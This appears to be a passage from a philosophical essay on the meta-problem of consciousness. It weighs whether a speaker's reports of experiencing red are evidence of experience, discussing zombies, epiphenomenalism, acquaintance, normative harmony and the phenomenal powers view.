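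The ratio is 1 only if we compare two beings with the same brain. Usually we don't know what is happening in a person's brain, and we can learn something about it from what they say. If a patient says during surgery that her foot hurts, the anaesthetist should conclude that she is probably awake, and therefore probably in pain. But this assumes that someone who is awake with a brain like hers feels pain, and her words don't support that assumption over the rival hypothesis that brains like hers feel nothing.

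William Robinson has used a similar point to defend the claim that experience has no effects. If the same brain event causes both pain and a remark about it, the remark can indicate the pain without being caused by it, just as a falling barometer indicates a storm. Moore rejects this defence in *Physical-Effect Epiphenomenalism and Common Underlying Causes* (2012), and Strøm-Hansen defends it against Moore's objections in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*. In the *Self-Stultification Objection* (2014), De Brigard discusses Robinson's attempts to show that rival theories make it just as hard to know our own sensations, and tries to return the burden of proof to Robinson. The barometer comparison seems sound if we already know that the brain event causes both the pain and the remark. But we learned to trust barometers by watching both the needle and the weather, and the researchers can observe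 the philosopher's pain only through her behaviour and her brain.

Hanson considers three responses: that nothing feels, that nearly everything feels something, or that we will never know. If he feels, he leans towards the second because it is simpler, with complex creatures differing mainly in being aware of their more complex feelings. One commenter objected that we could inspect an emulation to see whether it does what brains do, just as we can check whether a program calculates 2 + 2 or merely prints "2 + 2 = 4". Inspection would identify fakes, but Hanson already accepts that video game characters only repeat stock phrases. His doubt is about whether systems that pass the inspection feel anything.

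Hanson's argument assumes that feeling is something beyond the signals. People who think experience is a brain process will say that if the signals are the same, the feeling is too, so there is no case of the signals without the feeling to compare. Someone unsure whether experience is a brain process still can't settle the question from what the philosopher says.

### Starting with zombies that don't talk about qualia

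A zombie talks about red by definition, because it is a physical copy of someone who does. This might seem like a trick, so we could instead ask how likely creatures without experience would be to talk this way, without assuming that they do. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a summary of Yudkowsky's position that such talk would be extraordinarily improbable. If so, the likelihood ratio in favor of experience would be enormous. In *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, Alexander argues that such talk wouldn't be improbable at all.

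Alexander imagines zombies with human abilities who may or may not claim to be conscious. Like us, they can report some of what happens in their minds but not all of it. When they read a sign that says "Paris in the the springtime", for instance, they may report only one "the". Someone shows a zombie a rose and asks how it knows that the rose is red. It can't describe the light-sensitive chemicals in its eyes, since most people know nothing about them. It also wouldn't say that its mouth just moved, because people can tell speaking from a muscle spasm. Alexander thinks it would have to say that it received some visual information, examined it, and found that the rose was red.

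Alexander thinks the information must be something like a grid of coloured points rather than a verbal description, because the zombie can draw the rose's petals and the bend in its stem, which would take far too many words to describe. The zombie also recognises the picture within a tenth of a second, which it couldn't do if it had to work through a numerical colour code for each point, as people do when they try to read an image file as a list of numbers. So he thinks it would report that each point gives it an immediate and irreducible sense of a colour, and he asks how this differs from reporting the "mysterious redness of red".

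The argument makes a convincing case that the zombie would find red simple and hard to describe, but it does less to explain the philosopher's complaint about neurons. The zombie could say "I can just tell that it's red" and see no mystery in this, as people do when they recognise a familiar voice. Describing the zombie's information as a "sense" of colour also risks assuming the conclusion, because a circuit can respond quickly to a code without reading it as a number or sensing anything.

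Alexander isn't sure what would follow if creatures without experience talked about qualia. It would help people who think experience has no effects, because they would no longer need experience to explain the talk, but it would leave them with the coincidence that we both have qualia and say we do. He thinks it may help illusionists most, although they would still have to explain why it seems so obvious that someone is there to experience the rose.

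### Evidence that only she has

The realist can accept every step of the calculation and still say that it used the wrong evidence. The philosopher's belief that she experiences red isn't based on hearing herself say so. Chalmers argues in *The Conscious Mind*, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, that "it is having the experiences that justifies the beliefs".

If her evidence is the experience of red itself, its probability is zero on the hypothesis that she has no experiences. Updating her odds in favor of experience would then mean dividing by zero, so no finite odds against experience could outweigh this evidence. The researchers have only her words and her brain as evidence, so she could rationally be certain while their odds stayed where they started.

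The speaker might say, "My evidence isn't my sentence. It's the experience." But the model will have predicted that reply too, and her zombie twin would also give it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Chalmers, whose book gives this answer and whose zombie twin wrote the same book. Chalmers had said that he may be justified in his beliefs even if his brain isn't, because there is more to him than his brain, and Yudkowsky replies that the brain wrote the book.

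This reply shows that she can't use her words to prove anything to the researchers, but not that she lacks the evidence. A dreaming person may insist that she is awake, and we don't usually conclude that people who are awake can't know that they are. But being awake affects what people notice and say, whereas on the correlationist's view experience affects nothing. The correlationist therefore has to accept that the philosopher may have an excellent reason for her belief, yet that this reason has no influence on any argument she gives for it. This is a serious weakness in the view, though not a contradiction.

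Maung tries to reduce this problem with an account by the philosopher Brie Gertler, on which a judgment about an experience contains that experience, much as a sentence can contain a quoted phrase. The experience doesn't cause the judgment, because a part doesn't cause the whole that contains it. But without the experience, the judgment would have a different content, so Maung says it is no coincidence that the judgment is true. This might explain why a person's belief fits her experience, but it doesn't explain why her words do, because she would have made the same sounds without the experience.

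Others doubt that acquaintance could provide certainty. Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, suggests that people in some possible world might be directly acquainted with the redness of a tomato. If they heard strong but misleading arguments that colours are illusions, they ought to become less sure that anything red was in front of them. So acquaintance doesn't automatically make a belief immune to counterarguments. He also finds it implausible that every truth about a person's experience is automatically part of her evidence, because she would then have the best possible reason to believe obscure facts about it, such as exactly how many times louder one sound seems than another. Pautz's first reaction is still that he is sometimes certain he has an experience, but he suspects that nothing explains why he is certain.

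Beghetto (2024), in *The Realist Dilemma*, raises a related problem for Anna Giustina's view that a simple kind of introspection gives people infallible knowledge of their experiences. Beghetto argues that if "infallible" has a modest meaning, illusionism remains coherent, and that if it has a stronger meaning, it is doubtful that introspection provides such knowledge. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, separates experiencing red from knowing what that experience is like. Many realists say nobody can have the first without the second. If they are separate, a philosopher needs a reason to think she knows what her experience is like.

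Realists sometimes answer that experience is more obvious than any premise in an argument against it. This follows G. E. Moore, who in 1939 held up his hands to prove that there is an external world. Kammerer argues in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that the claim "I have experiences" lacks the kind of support this answer needs. Eric Schwitzgebel replies in *How to Defeat Higher-Order Regress Arguments for Skepticism* (2022) that Kammerer's argument resembles one by David Hume and fails for similar reasons. Hume started from the slight doubt even merchants have about their sums. He then asked how sure we can be of our estimate of that doubt, and how sure of that, until no confidence remained. Yet most people remain sure that 2 + 2 = 4. *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* (2024), by Loginov, defends Moore's original proof but argues that Chalmers's version can't refute illusionism.

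A correlationist has a further difficulty with memory and testimony. Even if the philosopher's present experience of red is beyond doubt, a theory about experience also needs evidence from past experiences and from other people. Swinburne's *Could anyone justifiably believe epiphenomenalism?* (2016) argues that we have reason to distrust an apparent memory if no past belief caused it, and to distrust testimony if the speaker's intention to say what she believes didn't cause it. He thinks both problems arise if conscious events cause nothing in the brain. Someone could answer that unconscious brain states store memories and produce testimony well enough. That would explain how we reliably remember seeing a tomato, but it is less clear how it would explain reliable memories of the way the tomato looked.

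### What has to match

Pautz agrees that there is a coincidence to explain but thinks Chalmers misidentifies it. Chalmers suggests that it arises whenever the processes behind our reports could have occurred without experience. But suppose experiences are identical with certain carbon-based brain states. Silicon creatures could then run the same processes and say the same things without having "experiences" in that sense. Pautz sees nothing miraculous about this, because it would mean only that we contain carbon and they contain silicon. Their states might be just as valuable as ours.

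Pautz thinks there is a serious problem only if experiences are distinct from physical states, they give people reasons by their nature, and only physical causes affect the body. The feeling of pain, for example, gives someone a reason to pull her hand out of a fire. If all three assumptions are true, a brain state makes her pull it out, while a separate experience gives her a reason to do so. Pautz calls this fit between what brains do and what experiences give us reason to do "normative harmony", and asks why it holds.

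Experience could have been badly mismatched with what people say and do. The laws linking brain states to experience might have paired every brain state with the same lukewarm feeling all over the body. A philosopher would still have praised a tomato's colour and argued about neurons, with nothing in her experience to support any of it. Or oranges might have tasted to us like rotten flesh while we ate them eagerly and said they were delicious. According to Pautz, the problem remains even if the laws couldn't have been different, because it would still be strange that the necessary laws were always the harmonious ones.

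Pautz thinks identity theorists can avoid the problem by denying that there are two things to match, but he can't believe that experiences are nothing more than patterns of neural activity. He doesn't think illusionism helps much either. Like Balog, he doubts that illusionists can explain how a brain represents an experience of red if nobody has ever had one. If the illusion of pain gives someone a reason to avoid it, illusionists may also have to explain why that reason fits her behaviour. Pautz says he has no good solution.

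### Making experience do the work

Realizationists hope to avoid the coincidence by making experience part of what produces the speech. The philosopher then says that she experiences red partly because she does, which is how we would explain most true remarks. But if something else could have carried out the same process, she would still have said it, and it still seems lucky that experience carried it out. A copy driven by that other thing would be just as likely to say it, so the likelihood ratio would again be 1.

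Mørch, in *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, proposes that experiences have their effects because of how they feel. On her view, pain makes people try to avoid it because it feels bad. She argues that we can imagine a billiard ball passing through another instead of pushing it, but we can't imagine pain, if it has any power at all, making someone with no other motive pursue it. If this is right, it is no accident that burning hurts and eating is pleasant, because animals that enjoyed being burned would have tried to burn themselves.

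Mørch draws on work by Harold Langsam to apply this to the sentence about red. When the philosopher attends to the tomato, her experience of red makes her believe that something red is in front of her. When she turns her attention inward, the same experience makes her believe that she is having an experience with a certain quality. She compares this quality with what she believes about neurons, finds them very different, and says so. Mørch admits that this is less convincing than the example of pain. She finds it neither clearly conceivable nor clearly inconceivable that someone could attend to an experience and fail to believe in it.

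Goff (2018) criticises this approach in *Revelation, Consciousness+ and the Phenomenal Powers View*. He points out that introspection doesn't seem to show that our experiences are causes by nature. Many realists believe that introspection reveals everything essential about the look of red. If it does, and it reveals no power to cause anything, that suggests the look of red has no such power.

Even if Mørch is right that pain makes people *try* to do something, trying is itself mental, so she would still have to connect it with the movements of a hand or tongue. She would also have to show that nothing except experience could produce the philosopher's intuitions. She sees no way to do this without a strong form of panpsychism, on which every causal power in nature belongs to some experience. She argues that ordinary panpsychism isn't enough, because it could be a law that electrons repel one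 another whatever their inner nature was like, and then their experiences wouldn't explain how they move. On her view, replacing a painful quality with a pleasant one would turn repulsion into attraction.

If all this could be established, no physical process could produce the philosopher's sentence without some experience taking part. But the sentence still wouldn't be good evidence that a speaker experiences *red*. A lookup table can output the same words, and if panpsychism is true, its parts have some kind of experience, though presumably nothing like seeing a tomato. Mørch would need to show that the particular process in the philosopher's brain requires an experience of red, and the researchers would need to look inside a speaker to check whether the same process produces her words.
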